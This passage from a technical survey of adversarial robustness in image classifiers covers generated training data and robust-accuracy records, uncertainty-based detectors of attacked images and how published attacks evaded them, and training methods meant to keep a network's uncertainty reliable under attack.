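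Web images that resemble the training set are hard to find for most tasks, and researchers have since turned to generated ones. They train a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training set and generate millions of new images with it by turning random noise into realistic images. They then train the network on batches that mix real and generated images.

Generators sometimes produce garbled images or images of the wrong class, so trainers usually apply another confidence filter. They generate more images than they need, run an ordinary classifier over them, and keep those with the highest probability for their class. For example, they might generate five million images and keep the top one million. This filter discards the ambiguous images that geometry-aware weighting would emphasise.

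*Data Quality Matters for Adversarial Training*, by Dong, Liu and Shang, suggests why such a filter can help. The paper measures the quality of each training image by how stably the network learns it during adversarial training. Low-quality images contributed little to robustness and could reduce it, and removing them largely relieved robust overfitting. Images that an ordinary classifier labels confidently are probably also learned stably, although the two measures may not agree on every image. However, a filter that is too strict might leave only near-copies of the easiest images.

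The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies from the RobustBench leaderboard for models trained with different kinds of added data. Each figure is the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced with perturbations of up to 8/255. WRN-70-16 is much larger than WRN-28-10.

| Added images | WRN-70-16 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | – |
| Real images from the web (2020) | 65.9 | 62.8 |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 64.2 | 60.7 |
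| 100 million generated (2021) | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| 50 million (WRN-70-16) or 20 million (WRN-28-10), from a better generator (2023) | 70.7 | 67.3 |

The rows also differ in training recipe, so small gaps mean little. But the better generator raised the smaller network's score by four points with a fifth as many images, which suggests that the quality of the images matters at least as much as their number. Added data can also make up for a smaller network. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images reaches 58.5%, slightly above the 58.1% of the far larger WRN-34-20, the best network on the list without added data.

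Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), ran the cleanest comparison, because they changed only the share of generated images. Their network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. They drew on 50 million generated images and measured accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

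| Share of generated images | 0% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 77.2 | 88.9 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Accuracy under PGD-40 | 56.9 | 62.6 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 73.6 |

Replacing just a tenth of the real images with generated ones gained nearly six points. Training on generated images alone was only 0.2 points worse than the best mixture. Transformers do badly on small datasets, as the clean accuracy of 77.2% shows, so other architectures would probably gain less.

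### The best robust accuracy so far

RobustBench's highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 75.28%, overstates the network's robustness. The network is the best one by Bartoldson and colleagues, with an added operation that discards small variations in its internal features. An attack that replaces this operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the unmodified network.

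Wu and colleagues went further in 2025, reaching 74.97% accuracy under standard AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. As of December 2026, this appears to be the best result for a network without randomness. Model size and training time explain part of the result. Their smaller transformer reached 71.3% after 2,000 epochs, and the larger one needed 10,000 epochs to reach 74.97%.

Added data accounts for roughly 14 to 17 of those 75 points. The lower figure is the gap between the first and last rows for WRN-70-16. The higher figure is the gap between the record and the best network without added data, and it is also the gain that Wu and colleagues measured by mixing in generated images. The estimate is rough because larger networks make better use of more data, so the effects of network size and added data do not simply add up.

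*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports 76.63% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a network that behaves randomly at test time and had no adversarial training. This figure isn't directly comparable with the record above because it comes from the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. If 20 runs are too few to average out the randomness, the attack follows a noisy direction and the accuracy looks too high. An attack with many more runs would help test this.

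On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. The network had a billion parameters and trained on a billion images, about 800 times as many as ImageNet contains. The result does not show how much of the accuracy came from the data and how much from the network's size. Most work on ImageNet has not tried adding data, and 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel compared in July 2026 used none.

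## Detecting attacked inputs by their uncertainty

The most robust networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images. A classifier that recognised these images could refuse to classify them. An uncertainty score seems a natural way to recognise them, since the defender would not need to know which attack to expect. Researchers have proposed many such detectors since 2017, but the best-known ones looked effective only until someone designed an attack to evade them.

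### Why an attack might raise uncertainty

Most possible arrays of pixel values look like static, and natural images fill only a thin region among them, called the data manifold. An adversarial change does not correspond to anything that could happen in the scene, so it probably pushes the image off the manifold, into a region with no training data. Networks whose predictions match on the training images can give different predictions there, and epistemic uncertainty measures this difference.

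Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built two detectors on this idea. One estimates how densely the training images surround an input. It uses the features $\phi(x)$ that the network computes in its last hidden layer and compares them with those of the training images $X_t$ of the predicted class $t$:

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

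The width $\sigma$ sets how close a training image must be to count toward the density. If an attack makes the network classify a ship as a plane, but the ship's features are still far from those of real planes, the density is low and the detector flags the image. The other detector flags an input if the network's predictions vary a lot over 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. This should help detect images whose features are close to those of real planes but also close to the decision boundary.

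Attacks usually raised dropout uncertainty and lowered the density score. On CIFAR-10, dropout uncertainty was higher for the attacked image than for the original in about 93% of cases under two of the attacks, and in 83% under a version of PGD that stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. When the same attack continued well past that point, the figure fell to 4%, probably because the image was then so far inside the region the network assigns to the wrong class that the network gave the same wrong answer whichever units dropout removed. The density score made up for this by falling in 99% of those cases. A classifier combining both scores separated attacked images from clean and noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.93 on handwritten digits, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on house numbers. Feinman and colleagues trained and tested this classifier on images from the same attacks.

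In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) argued that detectors should use only the epistemic part of the entropy, because total entropy is also high for ambiguous inputs that nobody has attacked, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. They fine-tuned a network to tell cats from dogs and attacked it with several methods. The epistemic score reached an AUROC of 0.73 against one iterative attack and 0.66 against another, but only 0.56 against a single-step attack. Total entropy scored 0.07 and 0.05 against the iterative attacks, so the network was nearly always more confident about attacked images than about the others.

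That result suggests a weakness in the epistemic score as well, because the score can never exceed the total entropy. If an attack brings a two-class network to 99% confidence in the wrong class, the total entropy is 0.056, so the epistemic score is at most 0.056, out of a possible 0.693. An ordinary attack that raises confidence in a wrong answer therefore lowers the score, even if it wasn't designed to. Smith and Gal also found "holes" in dropout uncertainty, regions of nonsense images that the network classifies confidently, and did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence.

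### Putting the detector into the attacker's objective

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including both of Feinman and colleagues'. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but not its weights. Their basic attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a target class $t$, by minimising

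$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the squared length of the change, and the second falls as the target's logit rises above the others. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and $\kappa$ sets how far above the others the target's logit must be.

To get past the density detector, they added a term for the score itself:

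$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \hat K(x') - m,\; 0\big),$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log \hat K$ on the training images. Suppose that the median is 20 and the attacked image has a value of 35. The extra term is then 15, and gradient descent changes the image until the value reaches 20. At that point the detector finds the image as typical as the average training image. They ran the attack in two stages, first finding a misclassified image and then changing it to escape detection. It worked on handwritten digits, though the average change had to grow from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10 no such effort was necessary. The ordinary attack already gave the image a *higher* density than the original 80% of the time.

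Dropout uncertainty was harder to beat. When the attacker didn't know about the detector, it caught 75% of the attacked digits and 95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. When Carlini and Wagner added the uncertainty score to their objective, the detector still caught 60%. They attributed this to the scale of the score, which depends on probabilities that can change by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no single value of the weight $c$ keeps the terms of the objective in balance.

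They then left the uncertainty score out of the attack. Each random choice of dropped units defines a fixed network, so they sampled $K$ of these networks and minimised the sum of their losses, $\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$. If every sampled network confidently chooses the target class, the predictions hardly vary and the uncertainty is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change had to be five times as large as for an undefended network, with a length of about 1.1. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, a change of this length shifts each value by about five of the 255 brightness levels, so people still could not see it.

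The table summarises all ten detectors. Principal components are the directions along which a set of images varies most.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on digits; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false alarms | Always evaded; change 10% larger on digits |
| Separate network that inspects the image | Catches 98% on digits; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false alarms | Always evaded; change about 10% larger on digits |
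| Separate network that inspects inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false alarms | Evaded; change 34% larger |
| Principal components of the image | Works on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by leaving the later components alone |
| Classifier that uses only the first components | – | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Catches 62% on digits with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
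| Statistical test on a batch of images | No detection, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
| Feature density | Works on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded; change 1.9 times as large on digits |
| Dropout uncertainty | Catches 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time; change 1.8 times as large on digits, 5 times on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring before classification | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks on digits | Evaded with no larger change |

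The detector based on the image's principal components worked on digits because of an artifact of the dataset. The images' border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and attacks change them slightly.

Secrecy would not have protected the dropout detector either. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different data, attacked one and tested the resulting digits on the other. The attack transferred 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the change was 15% larger. They still considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) describes the general problem that an attacker with enough gradient queries can make an image look more benign to a detector than natural images do.

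### The theoretical case for Bayesian networks

Dropout is a crude way to sample networks, so its failure might not carry over to better methods. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over the weights, which the training data turn into a posterior distribution that gives more probability to weights that explain the data. The network classifies an image by averaging the predictions of several sets of weights drawn from the posterior. The exact posterior cannot be computed for deep networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most accurate approximation in use, but it only works on networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and works on larger networks. Monte Carlo dropout is one form of it.

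*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proved that an idealised Bayesian network would make no confident errors, where a confident answer is one with a probability above 0.9. The idealised network is certain of the right answer on every training image and on every variation that leaves the class unchanged, such as a ship moved slightly to the left. Since its output is continuous, it also answers correctly and confidently in a small ball around each of these images. Outside the balls, its epistemic uncertainty must exceed 0.325, the entropy of a 90/10 split, so it cannot give a confident answer there.

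Gal and Smith point out that they did not prove such a network exists. Their condition on uncertainty also nearly assumes the conclusion, because it requires the network to be unsure everywhere an attack could succeed. The theorem is more useful as a list of what could go wrong, such as uncertainty that rises too slowly as inputs move away from the data.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a different argument, based on the attacker's gradient, for infinitely wide networks trained on unlimited data. If a network fits the data perfectly, its loss cannot change along the data manifold, so an attacker's gradient can only point off it. The paper shows that for every set of weights with such a gradient, another set fits equally well and has the opposite gradient. If brightening a certain pixel raises one network's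 loss, it lowers the other's. Averaged over the posterior, the gradients cancel, so an attack that follows the average gradient has no direction to move in, even though a gradient attack could fool each network separately.

This proof assumes that the data manifold is flat. It also covers only attacks that use gradients, and an adversarial example can exist within the limit even when the gradient is zero. However, Bortolussi and colleagues tested attacks that don't use gradients and reported that Bayesian networks resisted these better too.

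### Experiments that seemed to agree, and "Attacking Bayes"

Gal and Smith trained a small network with HMC on artificial digits. An iterative attack with a limit of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed an ordinary network's answers on 97% of images and the HMC network's on 32%. Random noise of the same size changed 23% of the HMC network's answers, so the attack seemed to do little more than noise. However, the attack drew a new network for every gradient calculation, so it probably estimated the average network's weaknesses poorly. On ordinary digits, *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues reported accuracy above 90% under attack.

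In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the published code behind these claims and those of Smith and Gal, and found errors in all of it. One common mistake was to apply softmax twice, once in the network and once in the attack's loss. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into 0.09, so the loss the attacker is trying to raise can only vary between about 1.5 and 2.5.

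Another mistake was to average the gradients of the sampled networks instead of attacking their averaged prediction. Suppose two sampled networks assign probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9 to the correct class. Their average loss is 3.5, and the attacker can raise it by more than 1 by lowering the first probability to 0.0001, but the average probability stays at about 0.45. To change the answer, the attacker has to lower the second network's probability. Very large logits also caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero.

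The robustness disappeared once Feng, Rudner and colleagues corrected these errors. Under a 40-step PGD attack on digits, the HMC network's accuracy fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2%, and the accuracy of a network trained with variational inference fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. In Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment, the code had also cropped the noisy images wrongly and let information leak between images in a batch. After the corrections, the detector did no better than chance, and the epistemic score had no advantage over total entropy.

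They then trained their own networks with the limits that are standard for each dataset. The two variational methods in the table fit a distribution over the weights and over the functions that the network computes, respectively. Results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

| ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Single-step attack | 40-step PGD | Selective accuracy under PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.5 | 24.0 | 4.7 | – |
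| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1 | 26.5 | 4.2 | 19.7 |
| Variational, over weights | 94.8 | 37.2 | 5.3 | 19.9 |
| Variational, over functions | 93.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 20.1 |

Under the single-step attack, the best Bayesian network looks 20 points more robust than the ordinary one. Under PGD the difference is gone.

The last column measures detection. Half of the test images are attacked, the system refuses the most uncertain images first, and the score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over refusal rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random refusal 50%, and a detector that refused all the clean images first 12.5%. PGD+, the attack in this column, takes 40 steps to push the network away from its original prediction and another 40 to lower the entropy, staying within 8/255 of the original image. It uses the network's own prediction as the label, so the attacker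 doesn't need to know the true class. Plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, did nearly as much damage, with scores of 20% to 23%. This fits what Feinman and colleagues had seen when their attack continued past the decision boundary.

The HMC networks did somewhat better. On digits, HMC scored 60% under PGD+, better than refusing inputs at random, while the other three methods scored between 18% and 27%. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, HMC scored 41%. A more accurate posterior may preserve some signal that the approximations lose, but the network had only 100,000 weights, and Feng, Rudner and colleagues leave open how larger HMC networks would do.

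They dispute the claim that the experiments support the theory of Bortolussi and colleagues, but not the theory itself. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) comes closest to a response. It trains Bayesian networks on attacked inputs and includes PGD+ among its tests, but its only image dataset is handwritten digits, on which Carlini and Wagner had found that defences often look better than they are. Other work still relies on weaker tests. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) tests robustness with the single-step attack, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports accuracy under that attack and a ten-step PGD attack.

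### Three things an attacker may want

PGD+ alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer with low uncertainty and the system accepts it. This harms whoever acts on the answer, such as a bank that pays a forged cheque. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that a Gaussian process classifier, used as a smooth stand-in for a Bayesian network, could be made to give a wrong output while its confidence and uncertainty both looked normal.

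An attacker can also leave the answer correct but raise the uncertainty until the system refuses the input. The entropy-maximising attack in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* could do this. The attack harms people whose legitimate inputs are refused and the reviewers who have to handle those inputs. Robust accuracy does not reflect this harm, since every answer is still correct. If operators respond to the refusals by raising the uncertainty threshold, confident errors can get through more easily.

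The attacker's remaining aim is to change the ranking of the uncertainty scores without changing any prediction. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes such an attack. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and refuses the 200 most uncertain. If 80 of the 100 errors are among the refusals, 2.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. An attacker who makes the right answers look uncertain and the wrong ones look certain can get all 100 errors accepted. Then 12.5% of the accepted answers are wrong, which is worse than the 10% error rate of a classifier that refuses nothing. An operator who monitors only accuracy over all inputs will see no change. The attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong, and according to Feng, Rudner and colleagues, Galil and El-Yaniv's attack uses the true labels.

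Attacks on unfamiliar inputs can combine these harms. Feng, Rudner and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with pictures of house numbers, which the system should refuse, and altered only the house numbers to lower the system's uncertainty about them. Selective accuracy fell from about 80% to 15%, because the system refused nearly all the CIFAR-10 images before any house numbers. They describe this as fooling the network into rejecting legitimate images, but that depends on refusing a fixed share of inputs. With a fixed threshold, the system would still accept the CIFAR-10 images because their scores would not change, though it would also accept the house numbers.

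### What a standard attack leaves unproved

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to sort simulated images into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, a task where errors could be deadly. They measured uncertainty as the variance over 100 passes with dropout. They illustrated the effect of attacks with one image of a grenade, which had an uncertainty of 0.22 before any attack. Two PGD attacks changed the prediction to landmine and raised the uncertainty to 2.5 and 5.6. Three single-step attacks changed the prediction to projectile but raised the uncertainty only to 0.28, 0.43 and 0.56.

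Neither attack tried to keep the uncertainty low. An attacker who knew about the score could first find a misclassified image and then reduce its variance, as PGD+ does with entropy, or attack many dropout versions of the network at once. The rise in the score shows that it responds to attacks not designed to evade it, but so did the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner evaded 98% of the time. Lekhak and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it may not work against every attack.

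The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so a variance score of 5.6 was probably computed from the logits. Logits tend to grow as an attack makes a network more confident, and dropout then makes them vary more in absolute terms. Part of the increase in variance may therefore reflect greater confidence in the wrong answer.

The study also sets no threshold and gives no false-alarm rate. One noisy training image that the network classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.84, higher than any of the three single-step attacks produced. A threshold low enough to catch those attacks would have flagged that image too. In mine clearance, frequent false alarms take up time and may teach people to ignore the warnings.

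### A checklist for testing a detector

Most of these steps come from recommendations by Carlini and Wagner and by Feng, Rudner and colleagues. The steps apply equally to networks trained to keep their uncertainty estimates reliable under attack.

1. Fix the threshold on clean images before attacking. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms. An AUROC hides this figure, and even 1% can be a lot. If 100 of a million inputs are attacked, it means about 10,000 false alarms.
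2. Count an attack as successful if the answer is wrong *and* the system accepts it. Report this share of all attacked inputs, next to the accuracy on clean images that the system accepts.
3. Attack the score together with the prediction. Try at least a joint objective and a two-stage attack, since the obvious way of adding the score failed against dropout. If the score is hard to optimise, attack whatever produces it.
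4. For a network that makes random choices, attack the averaged prediction over several samples, and judge the result with fresh samples. Keep dropout on but fix the normalisation layers, so that images in a batch cannot affect one another.
5. Restart the attack from many random points and count an input as broken if any restart succeeds. If a single attempt has a 30% chance, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance.
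6. Check that the attack itself works. Look for vanishing gradients and a doubled softmax, and raise the limit until the detector fails. If it never fails, the attack is probably at fault. Then try attacks that use no gradients.
7. Run separate tests in which the attacker tries to get correct answers refused, or to reorder the scores without changing any prediction. Report the share of correct answers refused and the error rate among accepted ones.
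8. Use more than handwritten digits, and publish the code. Feng, Rudner and colleagues found the errors in earlier work because its code was public.

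## Training a model whose uncertainty holds under attack

The detectors in the previous section examine a network after training. A network can also be trained so that an attack that changes its answer leaves it too uncertain for the system to accept that answer. This is less demanding than full robustness, since the network may still get attacked images wrong. But its uncertainty about correct answers also has to stay low, because an attacker may try to make the system refuse legitimate inputs or to reorder the scores without changing any answer.

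### Lower confidence for larger changes

Ordinary adversarial training pushes a network towards the same confident answer everywhere within the attack limit. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that this is why robustness ends so abruptly at the limit. A network has no sensible way to extend a confident answer to regions where it never trained, so adversarial examples often lie just outside. Their method lowers the target confidence as the change $\delta$ grows:

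$$\tilde y = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Here $y$ is the one-hot label, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\rho$, set to 10, controls how quickly the confidence falls. With ten classes, a change one tenth the size of the limit gives $\lambda = 0.35$ and a target of 0.41 for the labelled class. At half the limit, $\lambda$ is 0.001 and every class has a target of about 0.1. Half of each batch is unaltered images with their usual labels, so the network still learns to be confident about those.

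The training attack also has to change. Ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the right class, which may just spread probability across the classes and lead the model to refuse the image. Stutz and colleagues' attack instead raises the largest probability of any wrong class.

They illustrate the benefit with two inputs that lie exactly $\varepsilon$ apart and belong to different classes. Copies of one input make up 30% of the data, and copies of the other make up 70%. In adversarial training, the attacker can move each input onto the other, so the network receives confident targets for both classes at the same point. It can do no better than predict the more common class everywhere, which gives an error rate of 30%. Under the new method, the moved inputs have evenly spread targets, which do not outweigh the confident targets of the unaltered inputs, so the error rate is zero.

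Stutz and colleagues set the refusal threshold so that the system refuses at most 1% of the unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. They ran seven kinds of attack, most with many restarts, and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. The table shows percentage error rates on CIFAR-10. All rows except the first count only accepted images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
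|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, no refusals | 8.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
| Unaltered | 7.4 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Training attack, each value changed by up to 0.03 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Same attack with twice the limit | 100.0 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limit on the length of the change (L2) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Limit on the sum of the changes (L1) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| Up to ten pixels changed freely | 84.7 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
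| Border of three pixels changed freely | 96.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Blur, noise and similar corruptions | 12.3 | 16.2 | 8.5 |

The method did far better than adversarial training against several kinds of attack that neither had trained on, and it gave up much less accuracy on unaltered images. It refused every image that the attackers built from random noise, while the adversarially trained network accepted 75% of them. Against the training attack, it did slightly worse on CIFAR-10, but on house numbers its error rate was 39.1%, compared with 56.0% for adversarial training. TRADES had an error rate of only 43.5% against the training attack on CIFAR-10, but its network was about ten times as large. All of these networks are still vulnerable, and an attacker who stays within the training limit can get a confident wrong answer on about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images. Refusing 2% or 5% of the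 correct answers instead of 1% helped only slightly.

A weak attack would have made the method look much more robust. On house numbers, the most successful single attempt produced an error rate of 23.6%, and all 84 attempts together produced 39.1%. The gap was smaller for adversarial training, at 52.1% compared with 56.0%. When a network's output is nearly flat around an image, the gradient gives an attack little information about how to change the image, so the method's true error rate could be higher than 39.1%.

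*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that the training target controls the probability of the true class, but the true class is unknown in deployment, so the system has to use the largest probability instead. The two can differ when the answer is wrong. For example, the network may give an attacked image of a ship the intended probability of 0.1 for "ship" but 0.8 for "plane". The paper adds a module that corrects the confidence towards the probability of the true class, and proves that the corrected and ordinary confidence can together separate right answers from wrong ones under attack.

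### What adversarial training does without any changes

Training a model to give robust answers might already make its uncertainty harder to manipulate. The relevant attacks change a model's confidence without changing its predicted class. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested attacks that make a network underconfident, overconfident, as badly calibrated as possible or randomly confident. Each attack seriously distorted the confidence of both convolutional and attention-based networks with a small number of queries.

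Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, observe that every attack on uncertainty either raises or lowers the model's uncertainty about each image it alters. They therefore measure the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach for each prediction, and call the difference the uncertainty span. When the span is small, none of these attacks can change the uncertainty much.

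Their theoretical argument concerns two classes, A and B. Suppose that a certain image belongs to A with probability $z$, that the network gives A a probability of $p$, and that an attacker can lower the probability of whichever class is the label by $\beta$. The expected loss under attack is

$$-z\log(p-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-p-\beta),$$

and the value of $p$ that minimises it is

$$p = z - \beta(2z-1).$$

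Without an attacker, $\beta$ is zero and the best prediction is the true probability $z$. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best prediction is 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573. Adversarial training should therefore produce underconfident networks. Ledda and colleagues argue that this protects against attempts to lower the uncertainty, because the attacker starts further from a confident answer. Raising the uncertainty should also be harder, because with two classes the entropy is highest on the decision boundary, and a robust network keeps most attacked images away from it.

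The formula holds only if training reaches an equilibrium in which $\beta$ is fixed, and the rest of the argument is informal. A high starting entropy does not limit how far an attack can lower it. With ten classes, an attacker can also raise the entropy almost to its maximum without changing the predicted class, for example by making the model assign a probability of 0.19 to the right class and 0.09 to each of the others.

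The experiments covered 23 robust networks from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, with 8,000 images from each dataset and 150 PGD steps in each direction. On CIFAR-10, each network's average span fell between 0.335 and 0.920, out of a maximum entropy of 2.303. This range excludes one network with a span of 0.149, because its architecture is known to obstruct gradient attacks. On ImageNet, the average span ran from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a maximum of 6.91.

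On unaltered images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident, with accuracy 9 to 39 percentage points above their confidence. After an attack that raised confidence, only five were overconfident, by at most 6 points. On ImageNet, the four ResNets became overconfident by 12 to 28 points, but the four newer networks did not.

Unfamiliar images were harder to protect. Ledda and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from ten CIFAR-100 classes the networks had never seen, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones to make the networks appear certain about them. For one network, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.82 to 0.66, which is weak but still better than chance (0.5). For another, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35.

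All 23 networks are defended, so the conclusion that adversarial training helps depends on comparing them with earlier results for ordinary networks. Even small attacks could make those networks more certain about unfamiliar images than about any familiar one. The difference is probably large enough to trust. Ledda and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks and do not present them as exhaustive.

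### Robust accuracy and the ranking of errors

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckveldt (2026) compared adversarial training methods in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* and reached a less reassuring conclusion. They trained each method with the same two architectures, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. Their main measure is AUGRC, the summary of accepted errors, which they report in percent, so 8.00 means 0.080.

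The clearest example is IKL-AT. It resembles TRADES but measures the difference between the predictions for the unaltered and the attacked image with a modified KL divergence. With WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, its average accuracy over unaltered and attacked images was 69.90%, compared with 68.05% for plain adversarial training. Its AUGRC was nevertheless worse, at 8.00 compared with 7.85. Since higher accuracy lowers AUGRC, the ranking must have deteriorated. Averaging their results over the four augmentations shows where:

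| | Plain adversarial training | IKL-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered images | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| Accuracy, AutoAttack | 51.6 | 55.8 |
| AUROC, unaltered images | 85.1 | 78.7 |
| AUROC, AutoAttack | 96.7 | 91.6 |
| AUGRC, unaltered images | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| AUGRC, AutoAttack | 12.53 | 11.83 |

IKL-AT's confidence ranking separated errors from correct predictions less well than that of plain adversarial training, on both unaltered and attacked images. Under AutoAttack, IKL-AT still had the better AUGRC because its accuracy was higher, so its disadvantage in combined AUGRC came entirely from unaltered images. The result also depends on the augmentation, since IKL-AT had the better combined AUGRC with two of the four. Someone would have reason to prefer plain adversarial training here only if they expected few attacks.

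These findings are compatible with those of Ledda and colleagues, because a small span does not guarantee a good ranking. Suppose one network gives its right answers an entropy of about 1.5 and its wrong ones about 1.6, and an attacker can move any entropy up or down by 0.2. Another gives its right answers 0.2 and its wrong ones 1.5, and an attacker can move any entropy by 0.5. The first network has the smaller span, but the attacker can give almost any right answer a higher entropy than a wrong one. In the second network, the right answers cannot rise above 0.7 and the wrong ones cannot fall below 1.0. Being underconfident about everything protects a network against forced overconfidence, but it tends to bring the entropies of right and wrong answers close together, as in the first network.

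In Ledda and colleagues' own results, robust accuracy and span are only loosely related. A small ResNet-18 with 52.5% robust accuracy had the smallest reliable span of the CIFAR-10 networks, and a network with 63.9% had the largest. Adversarial training thus seems to make uncertainty much harder to manipulate than ordinary training does, but further gains in robust accuracy are a poor guide to which network will refuse the right images.

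### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues propose a method that trains the uncertainty directly. It starts from an evidential network, which outputs the concentrations $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution with strength $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$. On unaltered images, the evidence loss is

$$-\log\frac{\alpha_y}{S} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

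The first term is the cross-entropy of the label's expected probability. The published settings list a similar term, which averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution. The second term is the usual evidential penalty, where $\tilde\alpha$ is the set of concentrations after removing the evidence for the labelled class. The penalty's weight rises gradually to 0.1.

PGD searches within the usual limit for the change to the image that moves the log concentrations, $\eta_k = \log \alpha_k$, furthest from their values on the unaltered image, as measured by IKL-AT's divergence $D$. The attack does not use the label or require the predicted class to change. Training then minimises the evidence loss plus $\beta\,D(\eta, \eta^{\text{adv}})$, which encourages similar concentrations on the original and attacked images.

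Working with logarithms is useful because $\eta$ determines both the expected probabilities, which are exactly its softmax $\alpha/S$, and the total evidence $S$. If an attack changes no $\eta_k$ by more than 0.1, then $S$ changes by at most 10.5% and each expected probability by at most about 22%. Ordinary logits don't determine the total evidence, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

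Sournac and colleagues also bound the effect on the refusal decision, which they base on the entropy of the expected probabilities. If an attack moves a share $d$ of the probability between classes, the entropy changes by at most

$$d\log(K-1) - d\log d - (1-d)\log(1-d).$$

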